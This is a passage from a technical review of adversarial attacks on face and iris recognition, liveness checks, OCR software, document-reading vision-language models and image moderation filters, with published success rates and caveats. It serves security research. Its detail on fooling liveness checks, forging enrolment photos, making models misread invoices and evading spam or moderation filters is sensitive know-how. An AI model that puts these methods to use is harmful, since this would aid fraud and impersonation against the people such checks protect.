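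The standard calls for a separate APCER for each kind of fake, because an average over prints, screens and masks could hide one kind that always gets through. An APCER also means little without the BPCER at the same threshold, because a check that rejected everybody would have an APCER of zero. At a BPCER of 1%, an office with 1,000 employees would turn away about ten of them each morning.

### Coloured light on a photograph

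Cao and colleagues designed AdvColor, an attack in which the attacker shows the camera a printed portrait of the victim under coloured light. A program searches for a suitable colour, described by just three numbers, using only the liveness model's yes-or-no answers. Testing each colour under many simulated conditions, as the designers of printed stickers do, raises the average number of queries from under 100 to about 24,000.

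The target was a laboratory system. Its liveness model was trained on Replay-Attack, a public collection of 1,300 videos of 50 people, and its quality model and matcher were freely available. The researchers photographed the prints with an iPhone on a tripod and fed the photographs to the models on a computer. In ordinary light, 7% of the prints passed the liveness model. In the best arrangement of coloured light and camera, 96% did, and the overall success rate was 88%.

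It isn't entirely clear what the 88% is a share of. If it is a share of all the photographs, then 0.88 / 0.96, or about 92%, of those that passed the liveness model also passed the rest of the chain. The paper's written definition, however, counts only photographs that had already passed the liveness and quality stages, which would put success across all photographs at no more than 0.96 × 0.88, or about 84%. The first reading seems more likely, because the paper calls the figure the overall attack success rate and it stays below the liveness figure throughout the physical tests. On either reading, the matcher rejected few of the photographs that reached it, though strictly speaking it wasn't fooled, since the print did show the victim.

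Some colours worked on many portraits, so an attacker could reuse them without a new search. The best succeeded 95% of the time against the liveness model and 87% overall when the camera faced the print squarely, but only 60% and 42% when it viewed the print from an angle. The colours transferred poorly to a different liveness model trained on a much larger collection, where two of them succeeded in 31.6% and 10.5% of cases. A fresh search against that model succeeded on 98% of prints and screens.

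Two commercial liveness models did much better than the laboratory one. Cao's group sent them 500 photographs taken under random colours and from random positions, and the models accepted 10.6% and 3.2%. The researchers couldn't optimise the colours for these products, so a determined attacker might do better. But the products also had protections the laboratory system lacked. They required the area around the face to be in the picture, which can expose the edge of the paper, and one often refused pictures taken in coloured light before they reached its liveness model. The figures don't show whether the colour helped, because there is no rate for the same prints in ordinary light.

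AdvColor is conspicuous, which matters little at an unattended door. Cao and colleagues surveyed 40 people working in industry, of whom 78% considered visible attacks of this general kind more harmful than invisible perturbations and 98% considered them easier to carry out. The respondents had first seen a description of each attack and its reported performance, so laboratory success rates may have influenced their answers.

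### A reflected face

Pepper's Ghost is a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which angled glass reflects a hidden figure while the audience looks through the glass at the stage. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used it to lay a second face over the one in front of the camera. The result resembles a morph, a picture that blends two people's faces so that it may match both, so they tested morph detectors as well as face matchers and liveness checks.

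If the glass reflects a share R of the light, the camera receives

captured image = (1 − R) · face behind the glass + R · reflected face

The researchers estimated R at about 9%, so when both faces are equally bright, the reflection supplies 9% of the picture. At the strongest setting they used, the reflected face was ten times as bright as the other, and the two contributed about equally. The attack needs no access to any of the models.

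The test used existing portraits of 100 people. A laptop displayed one face, a tablet supplied the reflection, and an iPhone filmed the combined image. The table shows how five face matchers classified 8,482 video frames at a threshold that would accept 1% of strangers.

| Matcher | Frames accepted as the intended victim | Frames accepted as an uninvolved person | Videos with at least one false acceptance |
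|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% | 2 of 100 |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 0.38% | 19 of 100 |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 0% | 22 of 100 |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 0% | 27 of 100 |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.46% | 81 of 100 |

ArcFace had the most false acceptances, but none matched the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. The paper's summary reports a higher rate for ArcFace, 32.75%, at a looser threshold that would accept 5% of strangers, so a search of 100 people should produce about five false matches without any attack. At that threshold, only 6.73% of frames matched the intended victim, and 25.34% matched somebody who appeared in neither picture. The results for AdaFace and buffalo_l are better evidence of impersonation because every false acceptance matched the intended person. MagFace resisted the attack best, but it also failed to recognise 14.8% of the faces without a reflection.

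The liveness results are harder to interpret because all the faces were on a laptop screen, which a sound liveness check should have rejected even with no reflection. The three models tested accepted 90% to 95% of these plain screen images. At full strength, the reflection left one model's acceptance rate almost unchanged at 94.5% and lowered the others to 79.5% and 89.3%. The experiment doesn't show that a living person with a reflection in front of them would pass. Fitzsimmons and Czajka chose screens to make the test repeatable and expect the same results with people, but a living face has depth and movement, and they used no depth sensor.

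The four morph detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the frames at a threshold that wrongly flagged 3% of genuine faces. The researchers trained these detectors themselves because they couldn't obtain existing ones. The detector that missed 61% had also missed every ordinary digital morph, so its failure is weak evidence about reflections. Another detector caught all the digital morphs but missed half of the reflected ones, which is clearer evidence that the attack differs from ordinary digital morphing.

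*Ghost Attack* describes these failures as simultaneous, but it scores the three kinds of model separately and doesn't count the frames that fool all three. For buffalo_l, if the outcomes were independent, about 1% to 4% of frames would match the intended victim and pass the other two tests, depending on the detectors. A camera that takes many frames would give the attacker many chances, although a system could require the same result from several frames.

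### Altering the stored photograph

An attacker can get past a liveness check by changing the reference picture instead of the face shown to the camera. In an enrolment attack, someone registers an altered photograph that matches two people. Later, the second person stands in front of the camera with nothing on their face. They pass the liveness check because they are a living person, and they pass the face match because they resemble the stored picture.

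The altered picture x′ has to satisfy two conditions:

cos(f(x′), f(person A)) ≥ τ and cos(f(x′), f(person B)) ≥ τ

Here f produces the embedding and τ is the match threshold. If the embeddings of two strangers are at right angles, their similarity is 0, but an embedding halfway between them is 45° from each and has a similarity of 0.71 to both. With a threshold of 0.4, it would easily match both people. Making an ordinary-looking picture with such an embedding is the hard part.

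Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022), in *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, studied registration with a printed photograph, as for an identity document. They added a glasses-shaped pattern to the picture and fainter noise to the rest of the face. When they used the pattern alone, without smoothing, 24% to 34% of the examples that had worked as files still worked after being printed and photographed. Adding the noise and a new smoothing method raised this to between 71% and 89%. Stronger noise survived printing better but was easier to see.

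The printed tests used laboratory matchers and only ten examples for each combination of methods. Singh and colleagues measured whether the picture matched the second person, but not whether it still matched its original subject. If it no longer did, the picture might not get through registration.

*AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) addresses that condition with a scenario in which an employee wants to let an outsider into the building and sends the administrator a new photograph for the staff database. The photograph shows the outsider, with a faint perturbation that makes it match the employee as well. The perturbation is generated by a neural network trained to keep the similarity to both people high and the visible change small.

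In one example, the attack narrowly passed both similarity thresholds. Aliyun, a Chinese cloud company, recommends a score of at least 69% for adding a picture to someone's record, and its service scored the altered picture at 69% to 73% against the employee's three existing photographs. A different photograph of the outsider then scored 70% against the altered picture, where recognition required about 68%. A change in lighting at the door might have prevented the match.

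The larger test sent image files to three commercial services, combining ten source faces with 100 target faces. The thresholds corresponded to one false match in 10,000 comparisons. The last column gives the best result among the nine other methods tested, which always came from the older momentum iterative method.

| Service | Matched the target (AdvFaceGAN) | Matched both people (AdvFaceGAN) | Matched both people (best other method) |
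|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 79.3% | 62.1% | 34.3% |
| Tencent | 76.5% | 58.4% | 50.1% |
| Face++ | 89.8% | 68.3% | 65.2% |

At a looser threshold of one false match in 1,000, AdvFaceGAN's pictures matched both people in 80% to 90% of cases. Its advantage over the older method was large on Aliyun but small on Face++. These rates cover only the match between files, not the administrator's inspection. Huang et al. expect the picture to pass inspection because the perturbation is hard to see. But the picture still looks like the outsider, so an administrator who knows the employee, or compares the new picture with the old ones, should notice that it shows someone else. The attack is most plausible where staff check only that an upload is a clear photograph of a face.

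### Face-matching services tested alone

A commercial face-matching service takes two image files and returns a score, so researchers can test it without a camera. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) tested Amazon's CompareFaces this way in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*. They generated a new face that looks like someone other than the target, for example a person of another gender, but that the service matches to the target. Because they did not alter an existing photograph, there is no original for the face to resemble, so it is an adversarial example only in the broad sense that Gilmer and colleagues use.

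The method starts with 100 generated reference faces that share a trait, such as being female. The service compares the target's photograph with each reference face, and the 100 scores act as coordinates that locate the target relative to them. The attacker's own model combines the embeddings of the reference faces according to those coordinates, and a second model turns the result into a picture of a new face that keeps the shared trait.

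A hundred coordinates can be enough for a match, even though the embedding contains more. If the target is random and the embedding has d numbers, the average squared similarity between the target and its best approximation from k reference directions is k/d. With 100 directions and 512 numbers, the typical similarity is about √(100/512), or 0.44. Kim and colleagues put the usual threshold at no more than 70°. An angle of 70° is a similarity of about 0.34, and reaching it would take about 60 directions.

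The attacker can send all 100 comparisons in one batch because none depends on the result of another, so an operator looking for the step-by-step probing typical of other black-box attacks would find none. The attacker must also compare the reference faces with one another, which takes 4,950 comparisons if each pair needs only one. The attacker does this only once, before the attack, and can reuse the results for every later target.

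At Amazon's default threshold of 0.8, the attack succeeded up to 93.9% of the time on one collection of photographs. At 0.99, the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement, up to 13.7% of pairs still matched. On a collection of celebrity portraits, 8.6% to 41% of pairs scored above 0.99, depending on the chosen trait. Without any queries to the service, success at the default threshold was 24% to 48% on one collection and almost zero on another, so the scores the service returned helped the attack considerably. A service that returned only a yes or no would withhold those scores from the attacker.

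These rates don't measure an intruder's chance of getting through a door. An intruder would have to show the generated face on paper or a screen, and would therefore still have to pass the liveness check. A complete product also has its own cropping and quality rules, may limit repeated attempts, and sometimes has staff watching. The results for the two commercial liveness models in the AdvColor test show how much such details can matter. Remote identity checks are also vulnerable to an attacker who feeds a deepfake directly into the video stream.

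The matching service on its own matters more when the product accepts an uploaded picture. Kim and colleagues report that generated profile pictures passed account verification on some consumer platforms when the real person completed the live face check. As in an enrolment attack, the live face was real and the picture on file was false. This shows that a weakness in a matching service can carry over into a product, but a few successes with the researchers' own faces don't establish a success rate.

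### Iris recognition

Iris scanners have the same two-part problem. The scanner photographs the eye, usually in near-infrared light, and converts the texture of the iris into a string of zeros and ones. It then calculates the share of positions at which two strings differ. This share is about half for unrelated eyes, and a share well below half counts as a match.

A contact lens with a printed pattern can hide the wearer's own iris, which is enough for dodging. Impersonation would require reproducing another person's iris texture closely enough to match. A liveness check can test for either kind of lens by checking for printed dots or for a texture that stays still when the pupil changes size. A perturbation computed only against the matcher may make these signs stronger, so a successful match in an image file doesn't show that the pattern would work on an eye.

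## Making text-recognition software misread

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image into text rather than a score, so an attacker can choose which part of the text to change. A mail filter may search the text for spam, an accounts department may pay the amount in it, and a bank may copy an identity number from it. Unlike a forged document, the attacked image still shows people the true wording, and only the software's transcript is false.

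### From a page to a string of characters

*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes how OCR programs usually work. The software finds the blocks of text on a page, straightens them and cuts them into single lines. It scales each line to the size the recognition model requires, and the model converts the line into characters. Older programs also cut each line into separate letters and classified them one by one, so a bad cut could make them misread a character. Version 4 of Tesseract, a widely used free program, reads the whole line at once.

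Tesseract's network produces one list of probabilities for every three pixels of a line's width. A line 600 pixels wide gives 200 lists, usually far more than the number of characters in the line. Each list covers the possible characters and a "blank", which stands for no character. To turn a sequence of these symbols into text, the software merges identical neighbours and then removes the blanks, so 7, 7, blank, 3 becomes 73. Two identical characters in a row need a blank between them, so 1, 0, blank, 0 becomes 100. Changing that blank to a zero gives 1, 0, 0, 0, which becomes 10.

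Many sequences can produce the same text. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the usual training method for such networks, adds up their probabilities:

p(t | x) = Σ over a in A(t) of Πᵢ p(aᵢ | x), with L = −log p(t | x)

Here x is the image of the line, t is the correct text, A(t) is the set of sequences that collapse to t, and p(aᵢ | x) is the probability of symbol aᵢ at position i. The loss L is small when the correct text is probable.

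Suppose a line has only two positions, and at each the network gives 40% to "7" and 60% to the blank. The text "7" can come from the sequence "7, 7", with probability 0.16, or from "7, blank" or "blank, 7", with probability 0.24 each. These add up to 0.64, so the loss for "7" is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. Only "blank, blank", with probability 0.36, produces an empty line. A program that took the most likely symbol at each position would output nothing, even though "7" is the more probable text. Tesseract instead uses beam search, which keeps several promising sequences and adds up the probabilities of those that give the same text.

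### Models that write out the page

Newer models don't need to cut the page into lines. They encode the whole image and then write the text one token at a time, where a token is a character or a piece of a word. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, write the probability of an output y as

P(y | x, q) = Πₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, q)

where x is the page and q is the instruction or question given to the model. Each token depends on the tokens before it. In the CTC formula, the symbol chosen at one position doesn't affect the probabilities at the next, although the network does look at the surrounding part of the image.

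A generative model predicts each token partly from the tokens before it, so it can use learned language patterns to work out a smudged word. However, one wrong token can also cause errors in the tokens that follow.

### One wrong digit

The standard measure of OCR quality is the character error rate:

CER = (characters to insert, delete or replace) / (characters in the true text)

Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026) ignore capitals and spaces when they calculate the character error rate (CER) in *AIRRI*, a study of ways to stop software from copying coursework. Suppose an instruction reads "Transfer 1500 to account 7714", which is 25 characters without spaces, and the software outputs "Transfer 7500 to acount 7714." with a full stop at the end. Correcting the output takes three edits: replacing the 7 in the amount with a 1, inserting a "c" and deleting the full stop. The CER is 3/25, or 12%.

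If software misreads one character of a payment amount and makes no other mistakes, the character error rate (CER) is 4% for a 25-character text and 0.04% for a 2,500-character page. A page of the same length with 25 missing commas has a CER of 1%. The page with the wrong amount therefore has the lower CER, even though its error would make someone pay five times too much.

A high character error rate can also exaggerate the harm. Salaun and colleagues changed the appearance of nine university assignments until EasyOCR, another free program, had an error rate of 55.9%. They gave its output to ChatGPT and marked each answer from 0 to 2. The reported scores add up to 14 out of 18, compared with 17 for text from the unaltered pages. ChatGPT could evidently reconstruct much of the damaged wording, but it would have had fewer clues for reconstructing an account number.

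### Turning words into their opposites

Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract with full knowledge of its weights, which anyone can download. An untargeted attack could have produced gibberish that a reader would notice, so they chose the false text in advance and solved

minimise c · L(f(x′), t′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

Here L is the CTC loss, f is the recognition network, x′ is the altered image and t′ is the false text. As in the Carlini-Wagner attack, c balances the attack's success against the size of the change to the image.

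Reusing a prepared set of altered letters failed because the network interprets each letter in the context of its neighbours. A perturbation that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally", though both attacks replace "in" with "ex". Even a whole altered word may no longer fool the software when pasted into another document. The researchers therefore computed each perturbation for the complete line in which it would appear.

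Researchers tested an attack on the text-recognition program Tesseract using 120 pairs of words with similar spellings and opposite meanings, such as "ascend" and "descend", in 16 fonts. Tesseract misread 79% of the words in regular Courier as the chosen opposite, and 88% to 97% in each of the other fonts.

The perturbations were small, with an average L2 distance of about 3 per word. Tesseract represents pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1. If the distances use that scale, the squared changes add up to about 9, slightly more than the total from turning two black pixels white. Changing 900 pixels by a twentieth of the full range would also give a total of 9. Song and Shmatikov don't count the altered pixels, but they report that these were a tiny fraction of the image and lay only around the attacked words.

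Longer documents give an attacker more words to choose from. In a public collection of 7,945 emails from Hillary Clinton, 2,207 contained at least one word from the researchers' list of opposites. In one email about Afghanistan, changing "increase" to "decrease" in two places reversed the description of United States policy. In another, Tesseract misread the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19, and the length of a visit as 50 minutes instead of five. A grammar check wouldn't catch such changes, because the false text is as fluent as the original.

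The extracted text doesn't have to make sense if it goes straight to another program. Song and Shmatikov altered images of film reviews so that the text Tesseract extracted would mislead software that labels reviews as positive or negative. They started with 250 reviews from each of two collections, all of which the software had labelled correctly. The attack reduced its accuracy to 5% on one collection and 0% on the other.

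Changing the label with over 90% confidence required replacing about 30% of the words in the first collection. In the second, which used another classifier, replacing 1% to 2% of the words was enough for 99% confidence. The researchers also attacked software that sorts news posts into four topics, and it put 86.3% of the extracted texts under the topic they had chosen.

The perturbations didn't transfer to the older version of Tesseract or to other OCR programs. One of those programs, OCRopus, first turns every pixel black or white, which erases nearly all of a faint perturbation. Printing also made the attack harder. The researchers printed and scanned an image of "Superiority" that Tesseract still read as "inferiority", but its L2 distance was 14.3, almost five times the usual size. Tesseract rejects many images that noisy, and it even rejected one unprinted image with a distance of only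 2.34. These limits come from a 2018 test of an early release, and they may be weaker for software designed to read poor photographs.

### Perturbations disguised as watermarks

As with signatures, faint noise is easy to see on white paper. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, avoided this by putting the whole perturbation inside the shape of a watermark, which readers are used to ignoring:

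minimise L(f(x′), t′), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and (1 − Ω) · (x′ − x) = 0

Like the masks used for face stickers, Ω confines all changes to the watermark. One version of the attack only darkens pixels, because lightening the letters would blur them and white paper can't become whiter.

Their main target was an open-source program for Chinese, whose network chose among 5,989 characters. The researchers knew its weights and tried to replace one character with another in 158 pairs. They report a high success rate and show examples with an identity number and a figure in a company's annual report. Some of the altered images also fooled Tesseract, which they had not used to compute the perturbations. *FAWA* (2020), a follow-up from the same year, adds a search for a good position for the watermark over the target character, but still assumes full access to the model.

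The idea also works against models that read whole pages. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, covered pages with a repeated watermark and changed the brightness of its strokes. The watermark occupied about 8% of each page. The attack, called WASP, doesn't aim for a particular false answer. It makes the model's internal description of the page as unlike the original as possible:

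minimise (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, cos(zᵢ, zᵢ′))

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the lists of numbers that describe part i of the original and altered pages, and the cosine measures their similarity, as it does for faces. A plain average can hide a few regions that have hardly changed, so the researchers gave those regions more weight. This raised the success rate against one model from 87.6% to 96.8%.

The tests put 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages to two models that accept images, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. The attack success rate in the table is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, irrelevant or missing.

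| Change to the page | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Watermark with random changes to its strokes | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Watermark with optimised strokes (WASP) | 96.8% | 71.9% |

The random changes were about as strong as the optimised ones, so covering or roughening the text can't explain the difference in their effects. Fifteen volunteers judged all the text readable in about 98% of their ratings of the attacked pages, almost the same share as for pages with an ordinary watermark.

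WASP requires access to the part of the model that processes images. The altered pages could also work well against other models in the same family or with the same kind of image-processing network. Someone attacking a product built on a published model might therefore be able to use that model to prepare the pages. But WASP mostly ruins the model's answers, so it is more useful to a sender who wants software to miss something than to a fraudster who needs it to read a particular amount.

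Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, a program that first divides a page into regions and then transcribes each one. The errors came mainly from the first step. The program recovered most of the text from the altered image when the researchers restored the original division of the page, but it made severe errors even on clean images of the text when they kept the false division. An attacker may therefore be able to cause misreadings by disrupting how the program divides the page, without disguising any letters.

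### An answer the attacker chose

Many businesses ask a model for an invoice's total or due date instead of a full transcript. Pintore and colleagues attacked two such models, Pix2Struct and Donut, using 1,000 pages of real invoices with five questions each. They knew each model's weights, how it prepared its images and the exact question it would receive. An attacker could plausibly know the question, since an automated system may ask the same question about every invoice.

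For Donut, the usual training loss stopped improving before the model gave the desired answer. The researchers replaced it with one that measures how far each token of the false answer trails the model's favourite token:

L = (1/T) Σₜ (maxₖ zₜ[k] − zₜ[yₜ*])

Here zₜ[k] is the raw score of token k at step t, yₜ* is the attacker's target token at that step, and T is the length of the false answer. A target token that already has the highest score contributes nothing, so the optimisation concentrates on the others.

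With pixel changes of at most 8 on the 255-step brightness scale, Pix2Struct gave the attacker's chosen answer to one question almost every time. With a limit of 32, Donut did so in just under 80% of cases. The researchers saved each altered page and tested it on an unmodified copy of the model, which showed that the attack still worked after rounding and the usual image preparation.

When the changes had a limit of 96 and were confined to a square in the bottom right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side, the attack still worked almost every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut. Controlling several answers at once was harder. On Donut, the success rate was close to zero with only two questions.

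The false answers were stock phrases. With one question, the target was always "No Answer", which an invoice model may produce more readily than an arbitrary amount of money. Pintore and colleagues expect the method to work for any text, including payment amounts, but the success rates don't measure that. Both models were small and made many mistakes on these invoices before the attack. The experiment shows that an attacker who knows the question can hide changes in a page that make a model give a chosen answer, but it's weak evidence about how often a fraudster could change a total in a current product.

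### Attacks that see only the text

Outsiders who use an OCR service usually receive the text and nothing else. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tried to attack DeepSeek-OCR, a generative model, under this restriction. They compared each new output with the original using

ρ = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two texts and M is the number of characters in matching passages. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

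Without access to the model, the researchers had to estimate the gradient. They added a random pattern to the page, then subtracted it, and checked which version changed the text more:

g = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ · (L(x′ + h·uᵢ) − L(x′ − h·uᵢ)) / 2h

Here each uᵢ is a random pattern, h sets its strength, n is the number of patterns, and L is the similarity score the attacker wants to lower. With four patterns, each round uses eight queries, plus a ninth to test the updated page. Twenty rounds and one query for the original page add up to 181 queries, regardless of how many pixels the page has.

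In this August 2026 pilot, with a limit of 8/255, none of the nine pages reached the target similarity of 0.05 or less. The researchers also tried to replace specific pieces of text on Chinese pages, but the output didn't change.

On one page outside the formal test, the model failed more severely. It began repeating a passage, and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. Restoring the original output would take at least 19,636 deletions, which is a character error rate (CER) of more than 250% if the original output is treated as the true text. CER can exceed 100% because the software can add any amount of text. Even this page fell just short of the goal, with a similarity of 0.057.

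The goal was strict and differs from what most fraudsters would want. This test would count a successful change to an amount as a failure, because a single wrong digit on a page of 2,500 characters leaves the similarity at 0.9996. Sun and colleagues had not yet run the planned comparisons with random noise or repeated readings of the same page, so the repetition may have come partly from the model's own instability. Their result does not establish that generative OCR is either safe or easy to attack, but it does suggest that changing chosen words is much harder when the attacker sees only the output.

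Salaun and colleagues tested other attacks that use only the output text, to help teachers make assignments harder to copy into a chatbot. The attacks altered selected lines and often needed thousands of queries. The table shows the character error rate (CER) for the strongest attack, ADBA, on the university assignments. Each limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

| OCR software | Attacked lines, 8/255 | Attacked lines, 32/255 | Attacked lines, 64/255 | Full page, 32/255 | Full page, 64/255 |
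|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 4.4% | 6.3% | 49.8% | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Tesseract | 4.7% | 6.7% | 48.6% | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 19.8% | 21.4% | 57.9% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The attack had little effect when brightness changes were limited to 32/255 or less. It became powerful only at 64/255, a quarter of the full brightness range, which should be easy to see on white paper. A second attack, RayS, was much weaker at that limit, with a character error rate of about 11% on the attacked lines for EasyOCR and Tesseract. A third, SurFree, couldn't produce an altered image within the permitted amount of change.

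Plain visual clutter took less effort and was often more effective. A mixture of wider spacing, uneven letter darkness and stripes across the page needed no queries and raised Tesseract's CER on the assignments from 2.3% to 100%. Four experts on readability found vertical stripes acceptable but called diagonal ones unreadable. The mixture used 25-degree stripes, so it may also have made the text much harder for people to read.

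### Whether the rest of the page helps

GOT-OCR2, which generates text from the whole page, misread more than half of the characters in the attacked lines but had a character error rate of only 1.7% on full pages. Salaun and colleagues suggest that it uses the surrounding text to compensate for local noise. If so, reading whole pages would be a useful protection.

A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that only a few lines on each page were attacked, so the untouched text diluted their errors. When the limit rose from 32/255 to 64/255, EasyOCR's CER rose by 44 percentage points on the attacked lines and 2.4 on the full page, while Tesseract's rose by 42 and 2.2. Both results are consistent with the attacked lines holding about 5% of the text. GOT-OCR2's CER rose by 37 points on those lines, so dilution alone would produce a rise of about 2 points on the full page. The actual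 rise was 1.7, so context can explain little of the difference.

The result was more favourable on school reading passages. The same calculation predicts that GOT-OCR2's full-page CER would rise by about 1.5 points, but it stayed at 0.0%, possibly because context helped.

The comparison with isolated lines is also unfair to GOT-OCR2, which misread about 20% of the characters in them even at the smallest limit, where the attack hardly affected the other programs. The researchers think this is because the model was trained on complete pages. In the test of visual clutter, GOT-OCR2 had a CER of 30.7% on clean copies of the assignments, but a CER close to zero on pages from the same assignments with attacked lines. Until someone explains this difference, readers should be cautious about the near-perfect full-page scores.

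WASP is stronger evidence against relying on context. The models it attacked could also use the whole page, but most of their correct answers still became wrong. The attacker knew more than in the GOT-OCR2 test and altered strokes all over the page, leaving few unaltered areas to help the model recover.

Context helps least with the details a fraudster is most likely to change, such as payment amounts. The missing letter in "the patient has a high temp_rature" is obvious, whereas any digit could fill the gap in "please pay 4_50". A model could check an invoice total against the individual items, but only if the items are on the page and it reads them correctly.

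### Text that people read and models miss

Some text defeats OCR software without any computed perturbation. *ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the group that designed AdvColor) presents AdvSpot, a benchmark of 383 images of such text. It includes mirrored words, letters built from dots or symbols, and words hidden in the shapes of an AI-generated picture. Two people labelled each image independently, and the researchers kept only the text on which the two agreed. The images are adversarial examples only in the broad sense used by Gilmer and colleagues.

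The researchers also trained a model, ArmorOCR, to read this kind of text. They started with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that accepts images. A "teacher" copy received the correct text and a version of the picture altered to be easier to read, for example by shrinking or flipping it. The "student" received only the original picture and learned to match the teacher's predictions. A second stage then rewarded the student for finding the text, transcribing it and answering questions about it. The first stage used 50,000 synthetic examples and the second used 70,000.

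The table shows the share of questions about the text that the models answered correctly. The middle column gives the highest score among the seven other general models in the comparison, so the scores in that column don't all come from the same model.

| Kind of text | Qwen3-VL-8B | Best other general model | ArmorOCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in an AI-generated picture | 5.7% | 17.1% | 82.9% |
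| Built from symbols | 0.0% | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| Mirrored | 20.0% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Low contrast | 45.7% | 74.3% | 42.9% |
| Decorative lettering | 30.0% | 70.0% | 26.7% |
| All 13 kinds | 29.8% | 45.2% | 57.1% |

ArmorOCR improved most on text built from symbols or hidden in a picture, while its scores on low-contrast text and decorative lettering fell slightly. Those declines could be due to chance, because there are only about 30 examples of each kind. On SmuggleBench, a larger collection of text hidden from moderation software, the average score rose only from 13.3% to 17.1%. Training on particular disguises appears to help against similar ones without solving the general problem.

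Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model in its family, was the best general model overall. The comparison also included GPT-5.1, from 2025. Larger or newer models may well do better. Cao and colleagues didn't test ArmorOCR against perturbations computed from its own gradients, so its higher scores don't show that it would resist an attack like WASP.

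## Filters for spam, phishing and banned content in images

Making OCR software misread the text in an image helps a spammer only if the filter then makes the wrong decision. It may not, because many filters also use other evidence, such as the image's appearance or a web page's address.

### How the filter reaches a decision

The OCR software transcribes the picture, and a text classifier scores the transcript. The classifier may be a list of banned words, a neural network trained on harmful and harmless messages, or both. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Baidu's moderation service combines a neural network with a long list of banned words. Often a second model scores the picture itself, looking for nudity, a familiar logo or the typical layout of a scam page. A rule then combines the two scores, for example

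block x if T(OCR(x)) ≥ τ₁ or V(x) ≥ τ₂

Here x is the picture, T is the text classifier, V is the picture model, and τ₁ and τ₂ are their thresholds. Under this rule, an attacker has to keep both scores low. The rule can also raise more false alarms than either model alone. If each model wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, the rule may flag up to 2%. Replacing "or" with "and" would reduce the false alarms, but the attacker would then have to mislead only one model.

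An attacker can perturb an image to make the OCR software transcribe the wrong words or to lower the picture model's score. The attacker can also leave the OCR software alone and choose wording or spelling that the text classifier misjudges.

*MTTM* (2023) tested only the text classifier, using eleven kinds of change based on 2,000 real messages. The highest error rates were 83.9% for Google's text moderation, 51% for Baidu's and 82.5% for Huawei's, but the typical change caused fewer errors. Deliberate misspellings may be less effective in a picture, because OCR software that relies on language patterns may correct them.

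Song and Shmatikov attacked classifiers of film reviews and news posts by making the OCR software misread the text it passed to them. For each word, they listed similarly spelled alternatives and measured how far each one moved the classifier's score. They made the most effective replacements first and stopped when the classifier gave the wrong label. In one review, the OCR software read "a whole lot of fun" as "a whole lot of junk", and with a few other changes the score for a positive review fell from 0.91 to 0.07. The method needs access to both the OCR software and the classifier, and few operators publish their classifiers.

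Suppose a filter blocks any picture in which it finds at least one of three telltale words, and the OCR software misreads each word with a probability of 0.8. If the errors are independent, the filter misses all three with a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51% of the time. If the filter needs two of the words before it blocks a picture, it misses about 90%. A picture model that catches 70% of such pictures on its own would bring the 51% down to about 15%, again assuming independence.

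That assumption is doubtful, because the three words usually share a typeface and a background, and the same software reads them all. If the software fails to find the block of text, it misses every word. The filter could miss anywhere from 40% of the pictures, if the errors overlap as little as possible, to 80%, if they always occur together. The error rate for single words is therefore a poor measure of how many messages get through.

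### Image spam

The first long contest over these filters began in the mid-2000s, when email filters classified messages mainly by their text. Spammers responded by putting their text in an attached image, often an advertisement for pills or a tip to buy a cheap share, and leaving the body of the email empty or filling it with harmless text.

After developers added OCR to their filters, spammers used speckled backgrounds, uneven letters and stray lines to make the text harder to transcribe, much as CAPTCHAs do. They also varied each copy slightly so that a filter could not match it to a picture it had already blocked. Spammers could do all this without using gradients or knowing anything about a particular model.

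One response was approximate matching, which accepts a word with a few wrong characters. A filter that allows one error will match "st0ck" to "stock", but it will also match "stick" and "stack". Other filters ignored the wording and used properties of the picture, such as its colours and the amount of text in it. These filters could treat the disguise itself as evidence of spam, since senders of ordinary photographs have little reason to put speckles around the letters. This is a good argument for running a picture model alongside the OCR software, because an alteration that defeats one may be easy for the other to detect.

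Scammers still use the same idea on web pages. *PP3D* (King, Ozen and colleagues, 2025) describes pages that show important phrases as pictures, or use a custom font in which the stored characters differ from the ones on the screen. Software that inspects the page's code finds no suspicious words. OCR can recover the words from a screenshot, but the filter then has OCR's weaknesses too.

### Testing commercial moderation

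In March 2023, Wang and colleagues tested how well five commercial services detected banned text in pictures. They applied 21 visible changes that they had found in real posts to abusive messages, spam and pornographic text. Twenty people rated whether the content in a sample of the results was still harmful, and the average rating was 4.46 out of 5. The changes were the same for every service, so these are adversarial examples only in the broad sense.

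The table gives the share of abusive pictures that each service failed to flag.

| Change | Google | Microsoft | Alibaba | Baidu | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines through the text | 78% | 50% | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| Each letter turned separately | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48% |
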